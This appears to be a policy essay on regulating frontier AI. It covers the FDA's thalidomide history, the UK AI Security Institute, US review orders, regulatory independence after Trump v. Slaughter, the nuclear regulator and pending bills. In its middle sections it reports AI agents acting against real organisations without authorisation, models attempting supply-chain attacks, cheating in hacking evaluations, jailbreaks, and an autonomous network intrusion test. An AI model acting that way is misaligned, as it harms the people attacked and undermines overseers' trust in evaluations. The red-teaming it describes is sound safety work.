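The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, led to the 1962 law. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the agency, received the American application in September 1960. She thought the safety data were thin and later asked about reports of nerve damage. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March.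 By then thousands of babies abroad had been born with malformed limbs.

Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who refused to approve thalidomide, had not predicted that it would cause birth defects. Carpenter argues that the refusal reflected habits of scrutiny the agency had developed over many years, although newspapers presented it as one official's heroism. The Washington Post made Kelsey famous in July 1962, and a stalled drug bill passed Congress in October. Previously, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The 1962 amendments required the FDA to approve the drug first, demanded well-controlled studies showing that it worked, and gave the agency more control over experiments on patients. The FDA then issued rules dividing those experiments into three phases. Companies and regulators around the world adopted the same terms, including many that the FDA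 had no power over.

Different groups had different reasons to support the FDA. Academic pharmacologists liked its insistence on controlled trials, and members of Congress saw it as a protector of families. Drug companies feared that the agency would reject their drugs, but they also gained from doctors' confidence in the drugs it approved. A company thinking of fighting a decision had to consider that the public might side with the agency.

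Concern for its reputation also gave the FDA a reason to be slow. The public hears about a harmful drug that the agency approved, but the patients who died waiting for a good one are hard to identify. AIDS activists made those patients visible in the 1980s, and the FDA widened access to experimental treatments.

Both laws followed disasters, which helps explain their timing but not why the 1962 law so closely resembled what FDA officers were already doing. A more serious limitation of the FDA example is that the agency had a legal veto from 1938 onward, so we can't tell how far its reputation would have taken it without one.

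An AI institute would also find it harder to get credit for a similar success. Americans could see what Kelsey had spared them because companies had sold thalidomide in other countries. But developers often release a model in many countries at once, and when a developer fixes a flaw that British testers found, it fixes it for everyone, so there is no unprotected country to compare with.

### The British institute's record

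Ministers in Rishi Sunak's government created the UK's AI Security Institute in 2023 out of a temporary taskforce, without legislation. It could not require companies to hand over their models, so it had to make testing attractive to them. Companies get free testing from a specialist team that the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes as the largest in any government-backed AI body. They can also show customers and politicians that outsiders have examined their models. The institute has made arrangements with individual companies, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

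The AI Security Institute has published a great deal. Its *Updates on AISI's work* includes the tests it ran with its American counterpart in late 2024 on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before either model was released. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, and that all of them were vulnerable to "jailbreaks", techniques for overriding a model's safeguards.

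Some of the institute's publications embarrassed the companies whose cooperation it needs. The law professor Stavros Gadinis notes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that the institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak and published the result. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

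The institute also disclosed that during one of its own routine hacking tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It published an incident report, described changes to its security on 1 October and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. The incident was bad for a safety tester, but disclosing it probably gives the institute some credibility when it reports failures elsewhere.

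The clearest evidence of the institute's influence on developers comes from their own accounts. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had restructured its safeguards in response to a jailbreak the institute found, because patching that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness in place. Both companies had an interest in appearing cooperative, but they described specific changes. Neither described cancelling a release because of the institute's findings.

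The AI Security Institute published its hardest hacking test so far on 1 December 2026. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on the network, built it with the security firm SpecterOps and asked the National Cyber Security Centre to review the design. The institute then let three OpenAI models attack the network without human help.

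| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test is therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of what a customer could do with the public version against a defended company.

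We learn less from the test about the institute's authority. The institute's staff had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model a few days later, and the report came out about two weeks after that. The results supported the "Critical" rating for hacking ability that OpenAI had given the model at launch. Because the institute and OpenAI agreed, the test didn't show what OpenAI would have done if they had disagreed.

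Members of Parliament have noticed this weakness. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute's expertise but stresses that it is not a regulator. The MPs write that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company's safety assessment differs from the public one. They list ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of a legal right to see models or a power to stop a release, and recommend closing all ten. Reputation helped the FDA in roughly the same way in 1962, but the government can ignore a committee's advice.

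Rost is less favourable, rating the institute's legitimacy "strained". Rost judges legitimacy by whether a body publicly justifies its decisions in terms that the people subject to them could reasonably accept. A strained body partly meets this standard but has deficiencies that it cannot fix without reform. Rost rates the FDA's system for AI medical devices one grade higher, at "adequate", because companies must provide evidence that any qualified person can review, and the agency's advisory committees meet in public. The British institute would struggle to match this, because anyone repeating the Zero Energy test would need the model with its safeguards off, which OpenAI has good reason not to share.

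The rating is one analyst's judgement, and Rost accepts that others might disagree, especially near the line between "adequate" and "strained". Because the rating assesses public justification, more detailed reports could improve the institute's grade, but they would not give it any right to command. A statute could grant that right without making the institute's reasoning easier to check.

### Voluntary review in the United States

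The American government has many more ways to pressure developers, most of whom are under its jurisdiction. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, would decide which models crossed it and so counted as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.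 The order stated that nothing in its section on this procedure authorised compulsory licensing or any other requirement to get permission before releasing a model.

Lawyers doubted that participation would remain optional in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the substantial machinery it created. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* warned companies that participation might become an industry norm. Once the other leading developers submit their models, customers or insurers may well ask a developer that hasn't to explain why.

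Officials acted before the framework was in place. In June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI said it was restricting a new model at the administration's request. Hours later Anthropic said the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

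In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approved companies' releases (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Both statements could be true, since a company may be free to release a model while officials choose its first customers. The difference may matter little to a developer that sells mainly to large businesses.

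Anthropic and OpenAI thought the interventions were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, and Silicon Valley leaders complained that the process was ad hoc. Both companies had money at stake, so their view of the risks deserves some suspicion. The complaint about procedure is stronger, because a company cannot prepare for a review if it learns the standard only when officials object. A classified benchmark helps companies prepare only if officials share enough of it with them. It does little to help outsiders judge which side was right.

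Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the oversight that AI company leaders proposed that summer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opened, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an American-led international forum to certify companies and countries. Amodei was therefore asking for a regulator with more formal power than the one that had just inconvenienced his company. This makes some sense, because a regulator with a statute has to work within it.

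By 9 October the administration's language was firmer. According to The Straits Times, Trump's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

The American reviews got results more quickly than the British institute ever has, but they are weaker evidence of authority. OpenAI and Anthropic complied under protest, and may have done so only because officials could block exports or cause them other problems. OpenAI faced no comparable threat when it fixed the weaknesses that the British testers reported, and apparently did so because it believed their findings.

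### Why being right is not enough

Someone impressed by the British institute's record might argue from its expertise to a right to give orders:

1. The institute judges more accurately than developers whether a model is dangerous.
2. A developer ought to rely on the most accurate judgement available.
3. So if the institute finds a model too dangerous to release, the developer ought not to release it.
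4. So the institute has the authority to forbid the release.

The first premise is plausible for hacking. The institute's staff compare models from several companies, which no developer's staff can easily do before release. But the institute's staff were surprised by how soon Zero Energy fell. Their own publications also report cheating in all their hacking evaluations and show that an agent's measured ability changes with the amount of computing it may use, so such measurements are fragile. Step 3 also depends on a view about how much danger is too much, which skill at testing does not supply.

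The American philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that the fourth step does not follow even if the first three are sound. He calls this kind of inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" As with the retired scientists who were never wrong, the developer's duty comes from the danger, regardless of who found it.

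An institute that is unsure about a model might tell the developer to wait two weeks while it repeats a test. A developer with good evidence that the model is safe may still go ahead if the institute can only give expert advice, but has to wait if the institute has the authority to give orders.

Estlund rejects one possible repair to the argument, the premise that whoever knows best should be in charge. He holds that a justification of authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are even when there are some. Raz, who tied authority to how well people do by following it, would accept a version of step 4 without that condition. They therefore disagree about whether the people under an authority must be able to accept its credentials. Estlund's condition is hard to meet here, because a developer can nearly always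 find something to dispute in a tester's methods. Estlund counts only "qualified" objections, but then someone has to decide which objections qualify.

Estlund thinks people can sometimes be under an authority they have refused to accept. In one of his examples, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells an uninjured passenger to help the wounded. If it would be wrong for the passenger to refuse her direction, his refusal does not release him from it. Estlund calls this "normative consent".

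A developer seems to be in a similar position if it refuses a few days of testing for a model that could help criminals attack hospitals. But the flight attendant is the obvious person to take charge, whereas the developer could let the American centre or a private evaluator test the model instead. The example therefore supports a duty to let some competent outsider test the model, but does not establish that it must be the British institute. A legislature can decide which outsider has that role, as Congress did for medicines in 1938.

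### When a developer can withdraw access

Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit a model to the British institute for the second time in a month. The institute's reputation was as good as ever, but it was not enough to get the institute the models during the 17 days of the White House's request to hold models back.

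A simple model shows how much depends on the price of refusing. Let *b* be what the institute's help is worth to a developer and *p* the cost of being known to have refused it. Let *h* be the damage from an unfavourable public finding and *q* the chance of one. A developer that cares only about its own interests will cooperate when

*b* + *p* > *qh*.

If *b* is 4, *p* is 1 and *h* is 20, the developer cooperates as long as *q*, the chance of a bad finding, is below 25 per cent. As models become more dangerous, *q* will tend to rise, so the institute may lose access to the models that most need testing. A fine of more than 15 for refusing would secure cooperation even if a bad finding were certain. The institute could also keep access by softening its reports, which reduces *h*, but people would eventually stop believing them and its approval would be worth little.

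Reputation can raise *p* without a law. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that buyers should suspect a seller that could easily prove its product's quality but stays silent. If good models normally come with a British test, a model without one looks suspicious. This pressure depends on buyers noticing the missing test and on the developer having no innocent excuse. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model, according to Stan. But the White House request gave both companies a good excuse, so refusing probably did almost no harm to their reputations.

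The institute can do some of its work without permission. It can test a model after release, although any warning then comes late. It can also download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model. In 2026 it found that recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer that shuts the institute out can therefore delay it from learning what such models can do, but probably not for very long. The developer can still prevent the institute from finding flaws in the developer's safeguards while there is time to fix them quietly.

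The institute might also gain authority over private firms that test AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it help set the requirements for these firms, with the UK's national accreditation service certifying those that meet them. Government buyers, especially for critical infrastructure, would create demand for certification because testers would need it to win public contracts. A frontier developer could not change that by withholding a model. Ministers would first have to widen the institute's remit, and certified testers would still need access to AI systems worth testing.

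A legal right of access, which the MPs want, would address the problem more directly. But most leading developers are based in the United States or China, and British law applies to them only where they do business in Britain. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling in Britain. A developer could then comply or launch in Britain later than elsewhere, depending on how much it wanted British customers.

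## Independence from the government of the day

A regulator is independent to the extent that neither politicians nor the firms it regulates can direct its decisions. The UK AI Security Institute's staff work for a minister, and still would if Parliament gave the institute a legal right to see every frontier model. A minister who wanted an American company to build a data centre in Britain could tell staff to drop an awkward finding, or could replace their director. Politicians and firms use different methods to influence regulators, so a law that prevents ministers from interfering may not prevent companies from doing so.

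### Protection in law and in practice

Formal independence consists of legal limits on four kinds of political control. Appointment rules can require a legislature's consent or members from more than one party. Removal rules can give officials fixed terms and let a president or minister dismiss them only for misconduct. Funding rules can let a regulator collect fees, which makes it harder for a government to cut off its money than if it needed a yearly grant. A statute can also forbid ministers to instruct officials about particular cases. The British institute has no statute, so it has none of these protections in law.

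Regulators are independent in practice if their officials decide without political direction. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, shows that a regulator can be much less independent in practice than in law. Its five commissioners had seven-year terms, and a president could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Even so, the commission's priorities shifted with each administration from Bush to Biden, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Presidents could choose the chair and influence policy through the budget.

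In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the case. She was out of office for most of the following year, although the statute still guaranteed her a seven-year term.

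Legal protection seems, on average, to help regulators stay independent of the government. In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), the political scientists Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop compared regulators in many countries and found that agencies with stronger formal protection also tended to be more independent in practice.

### Making promises credible

The usual argument for independence assumes that politicians mean well but cannot trust their future selves:

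1. Elected politicians are often tempted to give up a long-term goal for a short-term gain, especially before an election.
2. Companies and the public know this, so they discount what politicians promise.
3. Politicians can make a promise more believable by handing the decision to officials whom they cannot easily instruct or dismiss.
4. So where a policy works only if people expect it to last, an independent regulator will serve the politicians' own long-term goal better than they would.

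The political scientist Giandomenico Majone made this case in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996), which draws on work by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. In 1977 they gave the example of a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. People build anyway because they correctly expect the government to protect the houses once they are standing. This can happen even if the government is not short-sighted, because by then protecting the houses is the best choice.

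A threat to block unsafe AI models has the same weakness. Suppose proper safety work costs a developer 20 and guarantees a pass, while a model that fails and stays off the market costs it 100. Let *p* be the chance that the government would really block a failed model. A developer that cares only about money does the work when

100*p* > 20,

which means when *p* is above 20 per cent. If the model is popular, thousands of businesses are waiting for it and an election is six weeks away, the developer might reasonably put *p* at 10 per cent. It skips the work, and the minister then faces the very choice that the threat was supposed to prevent. An official with a fixed term and a name for strictness might raise *p* to 50 per cent, and would then rarely have to block anything.

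Majone concluded that politicians who delegate to save time want an official who shares their preferences, but those who delegate to make their commitments credible need one who will resist when the politicians change their minds.

Most of the evidence on independence comes from central banks. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, 1993) found that developed countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no clear loss of growth or jobs. The economist Adam Posen doubted that independence was the cause, because a financial industry that strongly opposes inflation may bring about both low inflation and an independent central bank.

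The best reply to Majone is that AI regulation has no equivalent of the inflation rate. Central bankers pursue an agreed goal, and everyone can see each month how they are doing. People disagree about how much AI risk to accept, and an official with a secure seven-year term might keep applying a threshold that made sense in the first year but no longer does. A defender of independence can answer by giving the regulator less insulation from ministers. In Britain the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate needed to meet it. The same split would suit AI, with ministers setting the acceptable level of risk and the regulator deciding how to meet it. Ministers could still relax that level just before an election, but they would have to do it in public.

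### The democratic objection to independence

Chief Justice John Roberts argued against independence in the majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter*. He reasoned that officials exercise power over people who did not elect them, and are accountable only if they answer to a president who answers to the voters. A president, in his view, cannot fairly take the blame for officials who are safe from dismissal. "When power is exercised well, the people know whom to thank", Roberts wrote, and when it is exercised badly they know whom to fire. He also argued that officials protected from the president are seldom free of politics, because they tend to pay more attention to Congress instead.

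In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned the idea that regulators are neutral experts, partly because, as Moss argues, they have to trade off values. William Humphrey's dismissal from the FTC in 1933 led to the leading precedent on independent agencies. He was a former congressman who seems to have got the job mainly through loyalty to the Republican Party and connections in the timber business.

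Sotomayor replied that independence had democratic legitimacy too. Elected members of Congress had created dozens of such agencies over more than a century, and over a dozen presidents had accepted them. The protections also stopped presidents from using agencies to punish enemies and reward friends. This danger seems acute in AI, where a handful of companies could each gain or lose a great deal from a single decision and several of their leaders deal with the president in person.

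Roberts's argument also depends on voters being able to see what officials decide. In August 2026, five Democratic senators demanded answers about how the administration judged the national-security risk of frontier models (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They belong to the opposing party, but their complaint is hard to dismiss because the benchmark is classified. Although the officials involved all answered to the president, voters still could not tell whether those officials had done well.

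The objection that independence is undemocratic has little force when applied to the person who reports whether a model can write a working cyberattack, because no voter gains if a president can change that answer.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three, that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, and Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the president must be able to remove at will anyone who uses part of that power. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had allowed such protection in 1935 because the Court then considered the FTC's work partly legislative and partly judicial.

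Roberts identified three FTC functions as executive: writing rules with the force of law, investigating companies and ruling on violations in its own proceedings, and suing in federal court for penalties. An AI agency with any real power over developers would probably do at least one of these. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

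The Court left open a few questions that matter for AI, including whether the president must be able to dismiss the heads of agencies that only gather information. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate, and wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, is one such agency. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them. Congress might be able to set up a similarly protected AI testing office. The office could publish findings that embarrassed the White House, but it could not order a developer to do anything, and it is unclear whether it could compel one to hand over a model.

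The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is another exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court denied the government a stay in its attempt to remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor (DLA Piper, 2026). The majority classed the Federal Reserve among bodies that do not exercise executive power. In *Slaughter*, Roberts linked the Federal Reserve's special position to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the early republic created outside full presidential control. An AI commission could claim the economic importance of a central bank but not this historical precedent.

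The Court also did not settle how much power presidents have over an agency's lower-ranking officials. Department heads appoint many "inferior officers", who have limited powers and work under a superior. The Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain whether a president may now dismiss these officers directly and whether Congress may still protect them from dismissal. The chief evaluator of a government testing laboratory might well be an inferior officer, so the laboratory's independence in practice may depend a good deal on the answer.

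Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, expects presidents of both parties to use their new power, according to NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure*. Policy already swung between administrations, and he expects it to swing more. A developer deciding in 2026 whether to spend heavily on meeting a safety rule therefore faces Majone's problem, because it has to guess whether the rule will outlast the president.

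### Voting rules as a substitute

Congress still controls how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority vote. On a five-member commission split three to two between the parties, requiring four votes would give the minority party a veto.

But a president can fire the two minority members, as Trump did at the FTC, and the three remaining commissioners would be unable to act. The effect on AI would then depend on whether the law lets developers release a model that the commission hasn't ruled on. If developers need approval before release, no new models could be released, and a president who wants American companies to keep selling has a strong reason to keep the minority members. If developers may release unless the commission objects, every new model could be released,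 and a president who dislikes regulation can bring that about by firing the two members. A voting rule therefore protects a licensing agency much better than an agency that can only object.

Congress could also take back agency powers that it would never have trusted to a president. Gorsuch thought this would be difficult, because a president would probably veto the bill and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override it.

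### A promise or a private board

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), proposes a new federal commission, perhaps with five members, that could investigate developers, demand reports, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. Sunstein would like it to be independent but thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional authority to make it so. Instead, the president might publicly agree to dismiss members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the agreement, though Sunstein thinks it could still be important.

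Such a promise would probably restrain a president only as far as breaking it would be embarrassing. It might restrain one who had campaigned on AI safety, since a dismissal would then look like a betrayal. It would not bind the next president, and the FTC dismissals suggest that it would do little to restrain a president who had already ignored the same promise in a statute. Sunstein calls all his design notes preliminary, and leaves open whether the commission should license models or be funded by AI companies.

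Gadinis, a law professor, reads *Slaughter* the same way and gives up on a federal regulator, arguing that every agency now proposed for AI would ultimately answer to an official whom the president can fire. Gadinis would instead have a private board write the standard and outside auditors check that each developer had followed it. This arrangement is modeled on accounting, where public regulators can veto appointments to the international standards board but have no say over its rules. Gadinis argues that developers already have many of the necessary procedures. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But developers lack anyone independent to confirm that the procedures were followed.

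This would stop the president from influencing the text of the standard, but not its enforcement if enforcement is federal, because a federal official would have to decide whether to act on a bad audit. Giving the board its own power to punish might not help either. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which polices American auditors, is legally a private corporation, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated its members as government officers and struck down part of their protection from removal. Gadinis's board would be most independent of the president if customers, insurers or state governments required developers to meet its standard. State requirements, for example, could be enforced by officials such as California's attorney general, whom the president cannot fire.

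### The nuclear comparison

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an AI agency modelled on nuclear regulation. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, because it decided that the commission's predecessor had incompatible jobs.

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and keep it safe. By the early 1970s critics thought it was putting promotion ahead of safety. Long public hearings that began in 1972 examined whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a reactor from melting down, and revealed that some of the commission's own experts had doubts. After the oil embargo of 1973, the Nixon and Ford administrations also wanted a body that would concentrate on energy research. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 addressed both concerns by giving research and promotion to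 one new agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received most of the standard protections. It has five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, no more than three of whom may belong to one party, and the statute allows removal only for cause. Industry fees cover most of its budget, though Congress still approves the total. Justice Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies that the *Slaughter* decision was likely to bring under presidential control. Trump had already fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. If Congress modelled an AI regulator on the NRC today, it could give the regulator licensing powers and five commissioners, but it probably could not protect those commissioners from being fired without cause.

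Critics say the 1974 split produced a regulator that cared only about preventing accidents. Its officials could expect blame for a meltdown but no credit for cheap electricity. In a May 2025 executive order on reforming the NRC, Trump complained that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had gone into commercial operation, and told it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. NuScale said it had spent about $500 million and two million hours of work preparing the application for its small reactor design.

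The NRC's defenders answer that nuclear power had other problems. Utilities began cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity slowed. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates, Magdalena Klemun and colleagues found that the cost of the containment building in American plants more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Falling productivity on building sites caused much of the remaining increase. The NRC probably did make reactors slower and more expensive to build, but abolishing it would not have led utilities to build the missing plants.

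Both parties in Congress came to accept some of the criticism. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the commission to add to its mission statement that it should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear technology. This restored a little of the concern for those benefits that Congress had removed fifty years earlier, but it did not make the commission responsible for promotion again. Sunstein suggests that an AI commission should weigh costs and benefits when it makes rules, which would serve the same purpose from the start. An AI commission would still find it harder than a nuclear regulator to work fast enough. A three-year review is tolerable for a reactor that runs for decades, but most AI models would be obsolete before such a review ended.

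### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department. That department's basic job is to promote American business, so each proposal would create a conflict similar to that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Here the parent department, rather than the regulator itself, would hold both roles.

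| Proposal | Who appoints | Who can block a model | Who reviews models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House, July 2026, later revised) | The president chooses the leaders of the Commerce Department, where an under secretary would be in charge | Commerce Department, by suspending development or deployment | Private verifiers, licensed by the under secretary |
| MONITOR Act (Senate, December 2026) | The president, through the Commerce Department's leaders | The regulator, whose approval a developer would need before release | The regulator |
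| SAFE AI Act (outline, November 2026) | The president, through the Commerce Department's leaders | The government, under emergency powers | Government evaluators working inside the companies |

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers the development of frontier models as well as their deployment. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the July version, which applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Developers would publish their own safety frameworks, and the very largest would have to hire licensed verifiers to check how they manage risk. The under secretary would write rules on what a framework must contain, but Transformer reports that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. A president could therefore weaken the system by appointing an under secretary who licensed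 lax verifiers.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which reverses the usual default. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had also supported placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Such monitors could be independent of the company they work in but still depend on the president for their jobs.

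The SAFE AI Act would let officials stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, and would add civil penalties. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process for developers. Transformer notes that most of the measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for several generations of models.

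Under all three proposals, a president could dismiss the responsible officials, so it matters a great deal what happens when those officials do nothing. A president who wanted to help a friendly company under the FRONTIER or SAFE AI proposals would need officials only to do nothing, and inaction leaves few traces. Under the MONITOR Act, somebody would have to approve the model, so critics would at least have a decision to challenge. But a president hostile to a company could easily use the same requirement to hurt it, by having officials delay its application. Courts can order an agency to stop delaying, though a developer could lose its lead over its rivals long before a judge ruled.

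State law offers some protection against federal neglect. Transformer reports that none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, and Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the FRONTIER Act, explained that the original bill would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes an earlier Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. After *Slaughter*, such a clause makes the rules uniform but also removes the only American regulators whom the president cannot dismiss.

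### The AI Office inside the Commission

The EU AI Office is formally even less separate from political leaders than the regulators in the American proposals would be. It belongs to the European Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, and its director is a Commission official. The commissioners, who take the formal decisions, are mostly former national politicians. However, the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a French minister, for example, has no right to tell the Office to spare a French developer.

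EU law is part of the reason the EU has no independent AI agency. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has restricted the delegation of broad policy discretion to separate agencies. Later judgments relaxed this somewhat, but an independent agency that weighed innovation against catastrophic risk would still have invited a legal challenge. EU law therefore makes it simplest to leave such choices with the Commission. In the United States, the law now requires the president to control them.

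European judges have nevertheless rejected the idea that democracy requires regulators to answer to the government. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled against Germany for letting its regional governments supervise the authorities that enforced data protection rules against private companies. Germany argued, much as Roberts later would, that officials had to answer to a government which answered to parliament. The Court replied that it was democratic enough for parliaments to appoint the authorities' leaders and define their powers by law, and for judges to review their decisions. The AI Act takes the same approach to national authorities, which must act "independently, impartially and without bias", but it does not create an equally separate authority for the most capable models.

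The AI Office's lack of independence from the Commission matters because the Commission's other work can conflict with enforcement. The Office has staff who promote European AI as well as staff who enforce the Act, an arrangement that the US Congress ended for nuclear power in 1974. The commissioners who would approve a fine against an American developer also conduct the EU's trade negotiations with the United States. If they delayed the fine to get a better deal on tariffs, the Office's officials could object internally but could not impose the fine themselves.

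## What it means for rules to be responsive

A regulator independent of politicians still needs a way to tell when its rules should change. Writers on regulation call rules "responsive" in four senses, and officials can do well in one and badly in another. Suppose a developer releases a model without running a safety test its regulator requires.

Officials may respond to a developer's conduct. This is the best-known sense of "responsive" and comes from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992). If a developer skipped a required test but admitted it and ran the test at once, officials would let it off with a warning, but they would become steadily tougher if it stalled. To regulate this way, an AI regulator would need a good record of each developer's behaviour and a range of penalties.

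Officials may also respond to how well their own system works. Baldwin and Black (2008) argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* that regulators should consider not only a firm's cooperation but also attitudes inside the firm, the institutions around the regulator, how regulatory tools interact, the regulator's own results, and changes in any of these. In British sea fishing, one of their examples, boats could land their catch in so many places that nobody could tell how many offences inspectors missed. An AI regulator would likewise have to estimate how many other developers had skipped the test unnoticed, perhaps by auditing a few releases at random.

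In *Law and Society in Transition* (1978), the American scholars Philippe Nonet and Philip Selznick used the term "responsive law" for law that responds to social purposes. Officials treat a rule as a means to an end and revise it when it no longer serves that end. If a required test checks whether an AI model helps with chemical weapons, and the new danger is hacking, they would change the test. This requires a statute that states its purpose clearly and officials with enough discretion to act on it. But it is hard to hold officials to a rule if they can always appeal to its purpose.

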